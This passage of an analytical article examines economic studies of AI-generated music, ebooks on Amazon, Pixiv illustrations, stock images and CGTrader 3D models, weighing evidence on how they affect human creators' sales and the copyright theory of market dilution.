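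But Apple relies heavily on playlists that its staff choose, which may exclude AI songs without any formal rule. Also, according to a Billboard report cited by AppleMagazine, 65% of the AI songs on Apple Music have never been played, so listeners cannot have rejected them. Most human-made songs get few plays too, so a fair comparison would need figures for new uploads by equally unknown human artists.

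A few AI songs have reached the charts and attracted large audiences, which is evidence against a firm limit, and the blind test suggests that sound alone need not put people off. But hits are rare among human songs too, and a few successes do not show that people would welcome AI music in large quantities.

A service could test the claim by recommending AI songs and human-made songs by unknown artists equally often to randomly chosen listeners, with labels for half of them. The closest evidence is Shi and colleagues' finding that viewers stayed less often for AI video clips than for human-made ones, but many of those clips were advertisements.

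Even a real limit on AI music's share of streams might not protect every musician. Suppose AI music never exceeds 3% of all streams, and nearly all of it is background music for sleeping and studying. If such music makes up 10% of all streams, the people who compose it for a living could lose almost 30% of their streams to AI.

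## AI books on Amazon

Amazon sells about two-thirds of the world's ebooks, and anyone can publish one there at almost no cost through its self-publishing service, Kindle Direct Publishing. Amazon does not tell buyers which books contain machine-written text, whereas Deezer labels AI songs and stops recommending them. Two studies of this market reached conclusions that seem to conflict. The economists Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, found that AI books made readers slightly better off and did not stop established authors from publishing. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, found that self-published novels, even those whose text showed no sign of AI, earned less as AI novels multiplied.

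### Three times as many new ebooks

Reimers and Waldfogel counted new English-language ebooks by searching Amazon's catalogue for each month and category from 2020 to 2025. Releases rose from roughly 100,000 a month before mid-2022 to a peak of over 300,000 in late 2025. They then ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 randomly chosen books through Pangram's AI detector and counted a book as AI if the detector flagged any part of its preview. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

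| | New ebooks | Share with detected AI | New ebooks without detected AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.29 million | close to 0% | about 1.29 million |
| 2023 | 1.76 million | 23% | 1.35 million |
| 2024 | 1.84 million | 34% | 1.22 million |
| 2025 | 3.08 million | 53% | 1.45 million |

The monthly peak tripled, but the annual total grew only 2.4-fold. The number of books without detected AI did not fall over the period, so AI books, like AI tracks on Deezer, mostly added to the total rather than replacing human-made work. Some books in the last column may still contain AI text after the first 1,000 words.

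Growth varied widely by genre. From the best month of 2022 to the best month of 2025, monthly releases grew 9.1-fold in travel, 5.3-fold in self-help, 3.1-fold in romance and 1.3-fold in literature and fiction. FlowingData's *generated book slop* (2026), which summarises an article by the New York Times journalist Kashmir Hill, reports that the researchers had expected romance to be the most affected. Hill became interested in the subject after finding a machine-written biography of herself on Amazon.

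Amazon disputes the growth figures. It told Hill that its internal metrics did not show growth on that scale, but would not share them. The researchers' counts have weaknesses. Amazon's search page rounds large totals to the nearest 10,000, and a book listed in two categories may be counted twice. Double counting would inflate every year's total, but would exaggerate the growth only if newer books appear in more categories than older ones.

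If all the growth since 2022 came from AI books, they would make up 58% of the 2025 releases, close to the 53% the detector found separately. If releases had grown by only 50% and 53% of the 2025 releases contained AI, the number of human-made books would have fallen by about 29% since 2022.

### What readers gain from many weak books

Reimers and Waldfogel measure a book's quality by how many people use it, not by its literary merit. Amazon does not publish sales, so they used the number of ratings, adjusted for how long each book had been on sale. In older data, the correlation between ratings and sales was nearly 0.4 a month after publication and 0.6 after about seven months. The measure is therefore less reliable for books from late 2025.

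AI books got 61% fewer ratings than other books released in the same category and month, and their average rating was 0.2 stars lower. As the share of AI books among new releases grew, the average new book became less popular.

The result is different for books at a fixed rank. Suppose a category gets 1,000 new books a month and later gets 3,000. The 800th most popular book is near the bottom of the first group but well above the middle of the second, so the later 800th book can be more popular than the earlier one even if average popularity has fallen.

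In the January 2026 version of their paper, Reimers and Waldfogel found that the 100 most popular releases per category and month were no more popular than before. In the May revision, they found the same for the top 200. Books at lower ranks became more popular, especially in the categories that grew fastest, but few of these books sell many copies. In the January version, Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that half of the books ranked 100th sell fewer than 686 copies in five years, and half of those ranked 1,000th sell fewer than 57.

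To estimate what the extra books are worth to readers beyond their price, the researchers calculate consumer surplus. In the simplest version of their model, each person's surplus is proportional to

ln(1 + Σ exp(quality))

The sum covers every book on offer, and the 1 stands for choosing none of them. Because of the exponential, a weak book adds almost nothing to the sum and a good one adds a lot.

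Suppose a genre has 10 good novels, each with a quality of −2. The score is negative because most people would rather read nothing than that particular novel. Each adds exp(−2), or about 0.135, so the sum is 1.35 and the surplus is ln(1 + 1.35), or 0.856. Then 1,000 weak novels with a quality of −9 arrive. Each adds about 0.00012, so together they add 0.12, and the surplus rises to ln(2.48), or 0.907. Readers have about 100 times as many novels to choose from and are 6% better off, slightly less than the 6.5% they would have gained from one more good novel.

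The researchers' actual calculation also accounts for books competing more closely with one another than with other ways of spending time. If two thrillers are near substitutes, the second adds less value than the formula above implies.

### Why the estimated gain shrank

The January version estimated the gain at "a quarter to a half". Reimers and Waldfogel had not yet used an AI detector. They compared all books released in 2023–2025 with all those released in 2020–2022 and treated the difference as the effect of language models. The later period had almost twice as many books, and its surplus was 21% higher. In their simulations, permanently doubling releases raised surplus by 24%, and tripling them raised it by 53%. If the number of books had stayed the same, the lower average quality would have cut surplus by 13%.

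In the May revision, Reimers and Waldfogel used the detector to remove AI books from each year's releases and calculated how much consumer surplus fell. They estimated that AI books raised surplus by 0.44% in 2023, 3.26% in 2024 and 7.23% in 2025. The 2025 figure ranges from 3.2% to 9.8% under other assumptions about how closely books compete. In the abstract of the latest version, retitled *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, they write that AI books raised consumer surplus "only modestly".

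The revised method is better because it no longer attributes changes in human-made books to AI. But it could not have produced a loss, since adding a book always increases the sum. The model assumes that readers can consider every book, so it leaves out the time they spend looking past bad ones. Reimers and Waldfogel suggest that star ratings help readers choose, but about half the books in their sample had no ratings. The 7% gain is also relative to one year's new releases. The gain across the whole market is smaller, because readers can also choose from older books.

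### Who writes the AI books

AI books are less popular than other books, and most of the gap is explained by the fact that authors who use AI tend to be newer and less successful. Reimers and Waldfogel collected every book in eight smaller categories, such as US travel and romantic fantasy, and followed individual authors. More than 40% of the books by people who started publishing after 2022 contained AI text, compared with about 10% of those by earlier authors. In 2025, AI books had 78% fewer ratings than other books, but only 29% fewer than other books by the same author.

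Some of the new authors publish very many books. The tenth most prolific author in these categories released about 20 books a year from 2015 to 2022 and more than 100 in 2025. One person had 456 titles in the data, which had 37 ratings in total.

After adjusting for the usual decline in output over a career, the researchers found that authors active before 2023 published at a stable rate until mid-2023 and then published more. According to the abstract of the latest version, their output of books made without AI stayed stable, so the increase apparently came from books made with AI. This is good evidence that most established authors have not given up publishing. The study offers little evidence about their income because the researchers counted books, not earnings.

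### AI novels win a fifth of sales

Chakrabarty and colleagues directly studied sales of a narrower group of books. A large publisher gave them daily estimates of copies sold, prices and sales ranks on Amazon. They drew a random sample of self-published genre fiction, such as romance, fantasy and crime, released between January 2023 and March 2026, leaving out books that had hardly sold. They ran the full text of 14,419 novels through Pangram's detector and compared each book's sales from any advance orders to 90 days after release.

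| Share of the text flagged as AI | Share of novels | Share of copies sold | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

A novel with more than 25% AI text sold about half as many copies as one with none. With a stricter cut-off of 50%, AI novels made up 15.0% of titles and 7.9% of sales.

Those figures cover the whole period, during which AI novels' share of the sample's sales grew from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by the second quarter of 2026. Another 19% went to novels with a little AI text. AI novels also made up 31% of the newcomers to each genre's top 25, but these rankings include only books in the sample, some of which sold much less than the books on Amazon's own bestseller list.

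A few AI novels sold very well. The most successful earned $643,000 before Amazon's commission, from 80,431 sales, and eight AI novels under one author's name brought in $1.7 million. Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite "Coral Hart", who reportedly released more than 200 romance novels in a year under 21 pen names and sold about 50,000 copies. That averages about 250 copies per book, but few authors sell 50,000 copies in a year.

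### Does the evidence show dilution?

Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that these novels dilute the market, but their most striking figures are weak evidence for this. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2026, the cumulative number of novels released grew 38.3-fold, the number that sold at least one copy in a given quarter grew 19.2-fold, and quarterly revenue grew 8.9-fold.

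Much of this growth occurs because the sample starts in January 2023 and each quarter's new novels are added to the total. Even if the number of releases per quarter had stayed constant, the total after 13 quarters would be 13 times that of the first quarter. The 38.3-fold figure therefore means that the average quarter had about three times as many releases as the first.

Sales per book would also fall simply because older books accumulate. Suppose 100 novels come out every quarter, and each sells 100 copies in its first quarter and 5 in each later quarter.

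- In the first quarter, 100 novels sell 10,000 copies, or 100 each.
- In the thirteenth quarter, 1,300 novels sell 16,000 copies, or about 12 each.

The number of novels that sell has grown 13-fold while sales have grown only 1.6-fold, yet new novels do just as well as they did at the start.

Chakrabarty and colleagues compared the revenue of novels released in 2023 and in 2025 over each book's first 90 days, including advance orders. Among novels that sold at least one copy, revenue per book was lower for the 2025 releases in six of the eight genres.

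Average revenue per book can fall without any author losing money. If three novels earn $900 each and a new one earns $100, the average falls from $900 to $700, but the first three authors earn as much as before. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison using only novels with no AI text. Revenue per book still fell in seven of the eight genres, so weak AI novels pulling down the average do not fully explain the decline.

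Novels without AI text earned more in only one of the eight genres, which covers fantasy, the supernatural and horror. Their revenue per book there rose 35%. AI novels reached this genre later and to a lesser extent than any other, so the researchers take the increase as a sign that the decline elsewhere was not a general slump. But readers may simply have wanted more fantasy, and a single exception cannot rule that out.

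Reimers and Waldfogel's finding about who uses AI somewhat strengthens the case for dilution. If weaker authors switch to AI first, those left in the "no AI text" group should be better than average and their revenue per book should rise, but it fell.

Two other facts weaken the case. AI novels were already spreading in 2024, yet revenue per book rose that year for novels with and without AI text, and fell only afterwards. The study has no data from before 2023, so it cannot show whether earnings from self-published fiction were already declining. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe their comparisons as observational.

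They also found that novels without AI text held about 88% of the top 25 places in the genres and months with the fewest AI novels, and about 63% in those with the most. Part of this difference would be expected even if sales ranks were completely random, because AI novels would take more places as they became more common.

The cohort comparison is therefore fairly good evidence that human novelists' returns per book fell between 2023 and 2025, but weaker evidence that AI novels caused the decline.

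### Kindle Unlimited

Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service for borrowing books, costs about $12 a month and reportedly had more than five million ebooks, audiobooks, comics and magazines in 2025. Kindle Unlimited included about half of the ebooks in Reimers and Waldfogel's sample.

Kindle Unlimited could increase dilution in two ways. Subscribers can try an unknown novel at no extra cost, so an AI novel needs less appeal to get a reader. Amazon also pays authors from a shared pool for the books subscribers borrow, so, as with Deezer's royalties, extra borrowing of AI books can lower an author's pay even if the author loses no readers.

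Chakrabarty and colleagues compared genres where many novels are available on Kindle Unlimited with genres where fewer are. Novels without AI text outsold AI novels in both groups, but their lead in share of sales was 8.5 percentage points smaller in the genres with more Kindle Unlimited novels. This fits the idea that AI novels do better when readers can try them for free. The comparison covers only a few genres, because the researchers split eight genres into two groups and left out the middle ones. Readers in the two groups may also differ in other ways, such as how many books they read in a week.

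The study cannot detect the effect on the shared pool because its data do not separate borrowed copies from bought ones. The researchers calculate revenue by multiplying the number of copies by the price, so they may count a borrowed $5 novel as $5 of revenue, although its author is paid from the pool instead. Authors' real losses could be larger or smaller than losses calculated from these revenue figures.

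### How readers can gain while authors lose

The two studies can both be right because Reimers and Waldfogel estimate how much readers gain, while Chakrabarty and colleagues measure what each book earns. The formula for consumer surplus produces both results at once. In the model behind it, the share of people who choose a particular book is

exp(quality) / (1 + Σ exp(quality))

Take the 10 good novels and 1,000 weak ones again, and suppose there are 10,000 possible readers.

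| | 10 good novels | 10 good and 1,000 weak novels |
|---|---|---|
| Surplus per reader | 0.856 | 0.907 |
| Readers of each good novel | 575 | 546 |
| Readers of each weak novel | – | about 0.5 |
| Readers of any novel | 5,751 | 5,962 |

Readers are 6% better off, and each good novelist loses 5% of their audience. The weak novels attract about 500 readers in total. Around 290 of them would otherwise have read a good novel, and the other 210 would have read nothing.

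Authors can also publish more books while earning less from each. A novelist who used to earn $1,000 from each of two books a year might now earn $800 from each of three. Reimers and Waldfogel would count this as higher output, while Chakrabarty and colleagues would count it as a 20% fall in revenue per book. The novelist earns $400 more a year but has to write an extra book.

Reimers and Waldfogel found that the average popularity of human-made books stayed roughly constant from 2020 to 2025, while Chakrabarty and colleagues found that similar books earned less. The difference in subject may explain the conflict, since Reimers and Waldfogel's larger sample ranges from cookbooks to law, and genre fiction may have suffered more. The measures also differ. Reimers and Waldfogel averaged the logarithm of ratings, which reflects a typical book, while average revenue depends heavily on a few bestsellers.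 If weaker authors moved to AI, the average for the remaining human-made books could also have stayed level while individual authors lost readers.

AI novels made up about 20% of the sample's sales by mid-2026. If every one of those sales had replaced the sale of another novel in the sample, the other novels would have lost a fifth of the sales they would otherwise have had. That is roughly the most they could have lost to direct competition, and the true loss is probably smaller because some readers bought AI novels on top of their usual books.

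### Amazon's disclosure rule and upload cap

Since 2023, Amazon has required people who publish through Kindle Direct Publishing to declare AI-generated text, images and translations, even if they edited them heavily. They do not have to declare work that AI only assisted. Amazon does not show these declarations to readers, and none of the 14,419 novels that Chakrabarty and colleagues studied came with a disclosure about AI text. If publishers are honest, Amazon has data that could help settle the dispute over how many AI books it sells.

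Amazon also limits how many titles a publisher can add in a day, a spokesperson confirmed to NPR Illinois (2024). The limit was three when Amazon introduced it in September 2023, and Reimers and Waldfogel still describe a daily limit in their May 2026 revision.

Amazon's cap of three books a day allows 1,095 a year, about five times the reported output of "Coral Hart". About 3,300 accounts uploading at the limit could produce all of the 300,000 ebooks released each month in late 2025. The cap can stop someone from uploading thousands of files in an afternoon, but it does little to limit total releases, which roughly doubled after Amazon introduced it.

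### Market dilution in copyright law

AI companies train language models on large numbers of books, often without permission. In the United States, they defend this as fair use, a doctrine that allows some unlicensed copying. Judges consider, among other things, how the copying affects the market for the original work, usually by asking whether people buy the copy instead.

The theory of market dilution extends this. For example, a company might copy thousands of romance novels to train a model, which people then use to write thousands of new ones. The new novels don't copy the old ones, but together they may take sales from the authors whose books were used to train the model. The US Copyright Office has endorsed the theory, according to Chakrabarty and colleagues.

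In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in June 2025. PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) explains that he found the use highly transformative, so the plaintiffs needed to win decisively on market harm, and they offered no meaningful evidence of market dilution. But he wrote that training on protected works without permission will be illegal in many circumstances. The ruling covers only the thirteen authors and leaves open a separate claim that Meta distributed their books while downloading pirated copies.

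Another federal judge in California, William Alsup, had ruled days earlier in a case against Anthropic that training on books was fair use, but that building a library of pirated copies was not, according to Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025). He was unimpressed by the argument about competing works, which he compared to complaining that schoolchildren who learn to write well will produce competing books. Chhabria answered that a model lets one person produce competing books on a scale that no pupil could.

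Chakrabarty and colleagues, who include the copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg, present their study as the kind of evidence that was missing from the *Kadrey* case. It would help authors in a future case, but it leaves several gaps:

- **The market:** The study covers self-published genre fiction. The *Kadrey* plaintiffs include Ta-Nehisi Coates and Junot Díaz, whose readers may be less likely to accept an AI substitute.
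- **The model:** Nobody knows which models wrote the AI novels. In a 2025 survey of 1,229 authors, 85% of those using AI used ChatGPT, which Meta does not make.
- **The copying:** Competition without copying is not infringement. A court might ask whether a model trained only on licensed and out-of-copyright books could have produced the same flood of novels.

The researchers also looked for traces of existing books in the AI novels. They searched for phrases of at least five words that appear in no more than five books in Google's index and nowhere in a large snapshot of the web. Such phrases covered 45.0% of the text in the 50 top-earning AI novels, 37.7% in the top 50 novels without AI text, and 19.1% in a sample of 200 award-winning and shortlisted literary novels.

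This suggests that successful genre fiction reuses a lot of uncommon wording whether or not a machine wrote it, and that AI novels reuse somewhat more. It does not show that a model copied from any particular book. The matching phrases may come from other AI novels rather than human authors, since Google's index can include such novels.

The law on AI training is still unsettled. In June 2026, the *Kadrey* plaintiffs asked Judge Chhabria for permission to appeal, according to MediaPost's *Authors Seek To Appeal Pro-Meta Ruling Over AI Training* (2026). They pointed out that judges had already disagreed on the question, as Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports.

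Chhabria is also hearing a newer case that textbook authors brought against Meta. In October, he refused to delay arguments over who should be their interim lawyers, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria refuses to push back briefing on textbook authors' bid* (2026). If the textbook authors argue dilution, Reimers and Waldfogel's counts may not help them. Education and teaching had the least growth of any category, and its best month in 2025 had about 10% fewer new ebooks than its best month in 2022.

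## AI images on Pixiv and in a stock-photo library

The Amazon studies struggle to separate the effect of AI books from a general slump because they have no group of authors whom AI could not affect. Two picture sites come closer to having such a group. In October 2022, a company released an image generator that could draw convincing single anime-style pictures but not consistent comics, and its users began posting on the Japanese art site Pixiv. Two months later, a large stock-photo library announced that it would sell AI images in some of its markets but not others. Economists treated both events as natural experiments and used difference-in-differences to compare artists who faced the new competition with artists who mostly did not.

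### Illustrators and comic artists on Pixiv

Pixiv is the largest site for anime- and manga-style art, with more than 100 million registered users. Anyone can view the pictures for free. Artists use the site to find fans, who may subscribe to extra work, commission a drawing or buy a printed book.

The generator came from NovelAI, a subscription service for writing stories with AI, and cost as little as $10 a month. General-purpose generators such as DALL-E and Midjourney already existed, but NovelAI became far more popular on Pixiv. By July 2025, the site had about 360,000 posts with a NovelAI tag and fewer than 12,000 with either of the others.

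Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, report that AI generated about 22% of the illustrations and 4% of the comics posted in November 2022. Comics were less affected because the generator drew a character differently each time. When the researchers asked it twice for the same character playing a guitar in a business suit, the straps and shirt buttons did not match. Such differences hardly matter in a single picture but would spoil a comic with several panels.

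The researchers followed everyone who had posted before the launch, 674,668 illustrators and 59,887 comic artists, from April 2021 to March 2023. Fewer than 0.5% of these established artists switched mainly to AI. Illustrators who joined after the launch posted about 90% of the AI images. They each uploaded about 15 pictures a month, ten times as many as the established illustrators.

| Established illustrators | Change in monthly uploads, relative to comic artists |
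|---|---|
| All | −10.1% |
| All, counting only posts without AI | −11.3% |
| Those who linked to commercial sites in most posts | −14.3% |
| The most active 1% before the launch | about −15% |
| The rest of the more active half | −7% to −10% |
| The less active half | about +7% |

Earlier studies of artists featured by a site's editors found declines of 21% to 38%. Kim and colleagues conclude that such studies overstate the loss for artists in general. The researchers cannot explain the rise among less active illustrators, but suggest that some beginners used AI for sketches or details without posting AI images.

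The 14.3% for commercial illustrators is easy to misread, because the study estimates that they posted about 6% more after the launch relative to other illustrators. They fell behind commercial comic artists, whose uploads rose by about 12% relative to other comic artists. AI may have kept commercial illustrators from seeing a similar rise, or something may have helped commercial comics in particular, such as the return of large comics fairs after the pandemic.

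### Lost bookmarks and crowded franchises

Pixiv users bookmark pictures to save them to a personal collection. The site records the time of each bookmark, so the researchers could count each post's new bookmarks per month. After the launch, bookmarks per human-made illustration fell by 28.5% to 32.4% relative to comics. Artists rely on this attention to find paying fans.

A large number of new pictures could cause such a loss just by competing for the same viewers. In the first few months after upload, established artists' AI illustrations received about 63 bookmarks a month, and their human-made illustrations about 75. At those rates, if 22 of every 100 new illustrations were AI-generated, they would get about 19% of the bookmarks. If the total stayed the same, human-made illustrations would lose about 19% of theirs, well short of the estimated fall. The newcomers' AI pictures may have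 been more popular than these averages suggest. Or some viewers may have moved from illustrations to comics, in which case comparing the two overstates what illustrators lost.

The researchers also compared franchises, such as Pokémon or Naruto, because AI users copied some far more than others. For each franchise they calculated

index = AI illustrations per month after the launch ÷ all illustrations per month before it

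A franchise that used to get 1,000 illustrations a month and then also got 300 AI ones has an index of 0.3. The video game *Genshin Impact* had the highest index, while the indexes for the manga *Jujutsu Kaisen* and *Detective Conan* were close to zero. Kim and colleagues think the differences reflect how much training data exists for each franchise and how strictly its owner enforces copyright.

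Human illustrators lost more bookmarks in the franchises that AI users copied most. A rise of 0.5 in the index went with about 45% fewer bookmarks per post and 7% fewer uploads. The link with bookmarks is strong, but chance alone would produce a link with uploads at least this strong about 7.5% of the time. The pattern is evidence against the idea that illustrators posted less only because they feared that companies would train models on their work, since that fear would not obviously be greater among people who draw heavily copied franchises such as *Genshin Impact*.

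### How artists changed their subjects

Illustrators whose usual subjects attracted the most AI images also seemed to change what they drew. Before the launch, tags favoured by AI posts made up about a fifth of the tags used by the most exposed 15% of illustrators. That share then fell by 2.8 percentage points relative to other illustrators. The most exposed group also spread their work over slightly more franchises. A Pokémon artist might start drawing Naruto as well. The increase was equivalent to one artist in 17 adding a franchise in a given month.

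Kim and colleagues interpret this as artists hedging their risks, but the comparison could produce part of the change by itself. Suppose an illustrator happened to draw mostly black-haired schoolgirls in 2022, and AI users later favoured those tags. The researchers would put that illustrator in the exposed group because of what they drew before the launch. If the illustrator's subjects vary from year to year, their work the next year will probably be closer to the average, even if they have never seen an AI picture. Artists can also drop a tag without changing what they draw, since tags are only search labels.

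### Are comic artists a fair comparison?

Uploads by illustrators and comic artists moved together in the eight months before the launch, which makes comic artists a reasonable comparison group. But AI affected comic artists too, as it generated 4% of comics, and illustrations made up more than 40% of the work of 21% of the comic artists. If comic artists posted less because of AI, the 10.1% figure understates the fall among illustrators.

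Viewers who moved from illustrations to comics would cause the opposite error, because the extra attention would encourage comic artists to post more. This problem would affect bookmarks more than uploads. Comics and illustrations also diverged in August 2022, before the launch, when Japan held its first large summer comics fair since the pandemic. The evidence on uploads is therefore more reliable, although the fall in bookmarks is larger.

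The study covers only the first six months after the launch. In May 2023, Pixiv restricted mass uploads and changed how viewers could filter AI images, which may have reduced the losses. *When Adding is Subtracting* (2026), from NYU Stern, examines how such policies can also affect creators directly.

Image generators have since become much better at keeping a character's face and clothes the same from one picture to the next, so comics have lost much of the protection that made the comparison possible. The study is still good evidence of what happened when AI suddenly produced a fifth of new illustrations, but the comic artists' advantage in 2022 is weak evidence of how they are doing now.

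### Stock images with and without AI

A stock-photo library licenses ready-made pictures to businesses, bloggers and journalists, who pay a monthly fee for a set number of images. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied an unnamed library with almost half a billion images and videos. The library charges the same for every image and pays the artist a third of the net price.

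In December 2022, the library announced that it would accept AI images if artists labelled them, and the policy took effect six months later. Because of copyright concerns, it did not accept AI images that showed real brands or illustrated news. AI images could therefore appear in searches such as "tennis ball" or "road rage", but mostly not in searches such as "Starbucks" or "Gucci". Goldberg and Lam treated each search term as a market and compared about 1,450 markets open to AI with 395 closed ones. The labels are fairly reliable because the library checks images and suspends people who lie about using AI.

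Goldberg presented newer estimates at Northwestern University in May 2026, and the Ryan Institute's *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (2026) gives the abstract. The table shows the newer estimates next to those from the 2025 version.

| Change in open markets, relative to closed ones | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +119% | +136% |
| Active artists | +89% | +47% |
| Total sales | +48% | +82% |
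| New images made without AI | −20% | −15% |
| Active artists working without AI | −22% | −29% |
| Sales of images made without AI | −32% | −28% |

The 2025 figures that most people saw were lower because the paper's introduction presents logarithms as percentages. It gives a rise of 78% in images and 39% in sales, and Waikar (2025) repeats these figures in *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*, Stanford's account of the study. An estimate of 0.786 means that production was multiplied by e^0.786, or about 2.19, a rise of 119%.

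The 2026 estimates show that AI can greatly expand a market while human artists sell less. Suppose an open market used to sell 100 images a month and now sells 182, of which 72 are human-made and 110 are AI-generated. Human artists lost 28 sales, so roughly a quarter of the AI sales replaced human ones and the rest were new.

The artists who stayed may have lost very little. If 100 people used to sell 100 images and 71 people now sell 72, each sells about as many as before. The 2025 estimates are worse, with 78 people selling 68 images, or about 12% fewer each. These are rough averages, and the artists who stayed were probably better sellers to begin with. Some of the 29 missing artists may not have left, because the count of non-AI artists excludes anyone who switched entirely to AI.

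### Weak points in the stock-library estimates

Goldberg and Lam could see whether an image had ever sold, but not how often or when. In their main estimates, they assumed that any sale happened in the month of upload. When they spread sales over later months in the 2025 version, the increase in total sales shrank from 48% to about 13%, while the fall in sales of human-made images stayed at about a third. The evidence for a fall in human artists' sales is therefore stronger than the evidence for a large rise in total sales.

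The closed markets were also unusual in that 82% of their new images sold before the change, compared with 24% in open markets. The two groups followed similar trends, but a photographer who stopped photographing tennis balls might have switched to branded shops and cars, where AI could not compete. That would increase the number of images in closed markets and make the fall in open ones look too large. When the researchers gave more weight to the closed markets least like each open one, the estimated fall in human-made images was 13% instead of 20%.

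Some artists also left before they faced much competition. In the six months between the announcement and the new policy, the number of human-made images in open markets was already about 14% lower than it would otherwise have been. These artists, unlike those on Pixiv, had advance warning, and may have left in protest or because they expected their pictures to stop selling.

### Buyers who pay to search

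Goldberg and Lam explain these results with a model in which searching takes effort. Each producer decides whether to make an image by hand, make it with AI or make nothing, depending on the costs. Buyers decide whether to search at all. Those who do look at one image at random and buy it if they like it. A buyer's chance of searching is

average chance of liking an image + β × (share of producers who make one)

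β measures how much buyers care about having a large selection. In the researchers' simulation, β is 1 and a buyer likes a quarter of human-made images.

Suppose there are 1,000 buyers and 1,000 possible producers, and 300 producers make an image by hand. Each buyer's chance of searching is 0.25 + 0.30 = 0.55, so 550 buyers search and a quarter of them buy. After AI becomes available, 250 producers still work by hand and another 250 use AI. The results depend on whether buyers like the AI images as often as the human ones or only half as often. The numbers of producers are invented, whereas in the full model they depend on costs and expected sales.

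| | Before AI | AI images as popular as human ones | AI images half as popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images on offer | 300 | 500 | 500 |
| Buyers who search | 550 | 750 | 688 |
| Chance that a search ends in a sale | 25% | 25% | 19% |
| Total sales | 138 | 188 | 129 |
| Sales of human-made images | 138 | 94 | 86 |

Human artists lose about a third of their sales in both cases. If buyers like the AI images, the larger selection attracts more buyers and total sales rise. If they don't, wasted searches outweigh the benefit of the larger selection and the whole market shrinks. As in the middle column, the library's total sales rose but each image's chance of selling fell. In the example, that chance falls from 46% to 38%.

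Buyers can lose out in this model, unlike in the consumer surplus formula that Reimers and Waldfogel used for ebooks, where an extra book never hurts readers. The model's least realistic assumption is that buyers see one image at random. Real buyers can scroll through hundreds of thumbnails, which the library orders mainly by relevance. A good ranking would keep poor AI images from wasting much of buyers' time, so the outcome depends partly on the ranking software.

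### Does less human work mean less distinctive work?

In both cases, people posted fewer human-made pictures. To test whether the remaining art had become more or less distinctive, Goldberg and Lam used software to turn each image into a list of about a thousand numbers, as neural retrievers do with text, and compared the lists.

According to the 2026 abstract, AI images cluster heavily, which may limit their value to buyers, and human artists have responded by moving into niches. For example, if AI users fill the "tennis ball" market with glossy yellow balls on sunny courts, a photographer might do better with a picture of a ball that a dog has chewed.

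The 2025 version put more emphasis on the variety that AI added, because the new images were less like those already on the market. Both findings can be true, since hundreds of similar pictures can all differ from the older ones. However, the 2025 estimates also showed human-made images becoming slightly less varied, probably because artists had left. The evidence for a move into niches is therefore newer and less settled than the evidence that human artists lost sales. A niche may also be too small to support many photographers.

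Goldberg and Lam also found that the quality of human-made images rose by 2%, which suggests that weaker artists left. In the 2025 version, they measured quality with software trained to recognize which images sold before AI arrived. A strange and original photograph could score badly because it looks unlike anything that used to sell. The rise is therefore evidence that the remaining pictures were more commercial, but not that they were more distinctive.

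Pixiv offers less evidence because the site restricts the collection of images, so Kim and colleagues could study only tags, dates and bookmarks. Uploads fell most among people who had posted more than 12 pictures a month. The number of uploads alone can't show whether these people dropped quick sketches and spent longer on each picture, or lost interest in their best work as well.

About three-quarters of the human-made illustrations in the study were fan art based on existing franchises. But original work had the second-highest AI index, after *Genshin Impact*. Artists who draw only their own characters can't switch to a franchise that AI users have ignored, as fan artists can. If originality makes art distinctive, some of the most distinctive artists on Pixiv were also among the most exposed to competition from AI images.

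### CGTrader's 3D models

AI images sold well in the stock library, but AI items have done much worse on CGTrader, a marketplace where game designers, architects and owners of 3D printers buy digital models of objects. The site has over two million models and began letting designers sell AI-generated ones in about 2025, according to Rogelberg's *'Buyers aren't yet opening their wallets'* (2026).

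CGTrader's *3D Model Market Trends 2026* (2026) covers the company's own sales between June 2025 and May 2026. AI-generated models made up 17.6% of uploads, but only 2.6% of purchases and 1.1% of revenue. News sites reported this contrast widely. 404 Media's *AI Generated 3D Models Flood Market* concluded that most people weren't interested in paying for AI models, and the headline of Tangermann's *The Economy Has Spoken* (2026) described AI-generated work as having "almost zero value".

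Like the comparison of uploads with streams on Deezer, this one is weak because it compares new items with sales from the whole catalogue. CGTrader says that supply grew by 18.5% over the year. If that refers to the whole catalogue, then for every 100 models at the start of the year, 18.5 were added, of which 17.6%, or about 3.3, were AI-generated. AI models would then make up about 2.7% of the 118.5 models on sale at the end of the year, almost the same as their 2.6% share of purchases, so an AI model would have sold about as often as the average model.

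AI-generated models accounted for 2.6% of purchases on CGTrader but only 1.1% of revenue, so their average sale brought in about 42% of the site-wide average. Comparing AI-generated and human-made models from the same month would be fairer, but CGTrader does not publish those figures.

AI's share of purchases rose from about 1% to 3.5% during the year, while its share of uploads rose from about 15% to 24%. Tangermann quotes the company as saying that AI uploads are growing faster than AI purchases, which is true in percentage points. In relative terms, AI's share of purchases grew faster, more than tripling while its share of uploads rose by about 60%.

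CGTrader has an interest in telling designers that their work is holding its value, and its announcement thanks them and calls the report "a portrait of your work holding up under pressure". But its survey of buyers suggests that quality is a real problem. In the survey, 5% of buyers said AI models work well, 7% used them only after heavy editing, and 20% had found them not good enough. Among people who buy models for 3D printing, only about 4% said AI models work well. A 3D printer needs a model with the right scale and no gaps in its surface, whereas a blog can use a picture of a tennis ball even if the court looks slightly wrong. 3D generators are also less mature than image generators, and both factors probably explain some of the difference from the stock library.

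Human designers could still lose money because of AI-generated 3D models, even though few people buy them. Prices on CGTrader fell by 9.7% during the year, with the largest falls among the lowest-rated models. CGTrader says the pressure on sellers is concentrated in categories that are easy to fill, such as furniture and food, where supply keeps rising. Its figures do not separate the effect of AI-generated models on prices from that of additional human-made ones.

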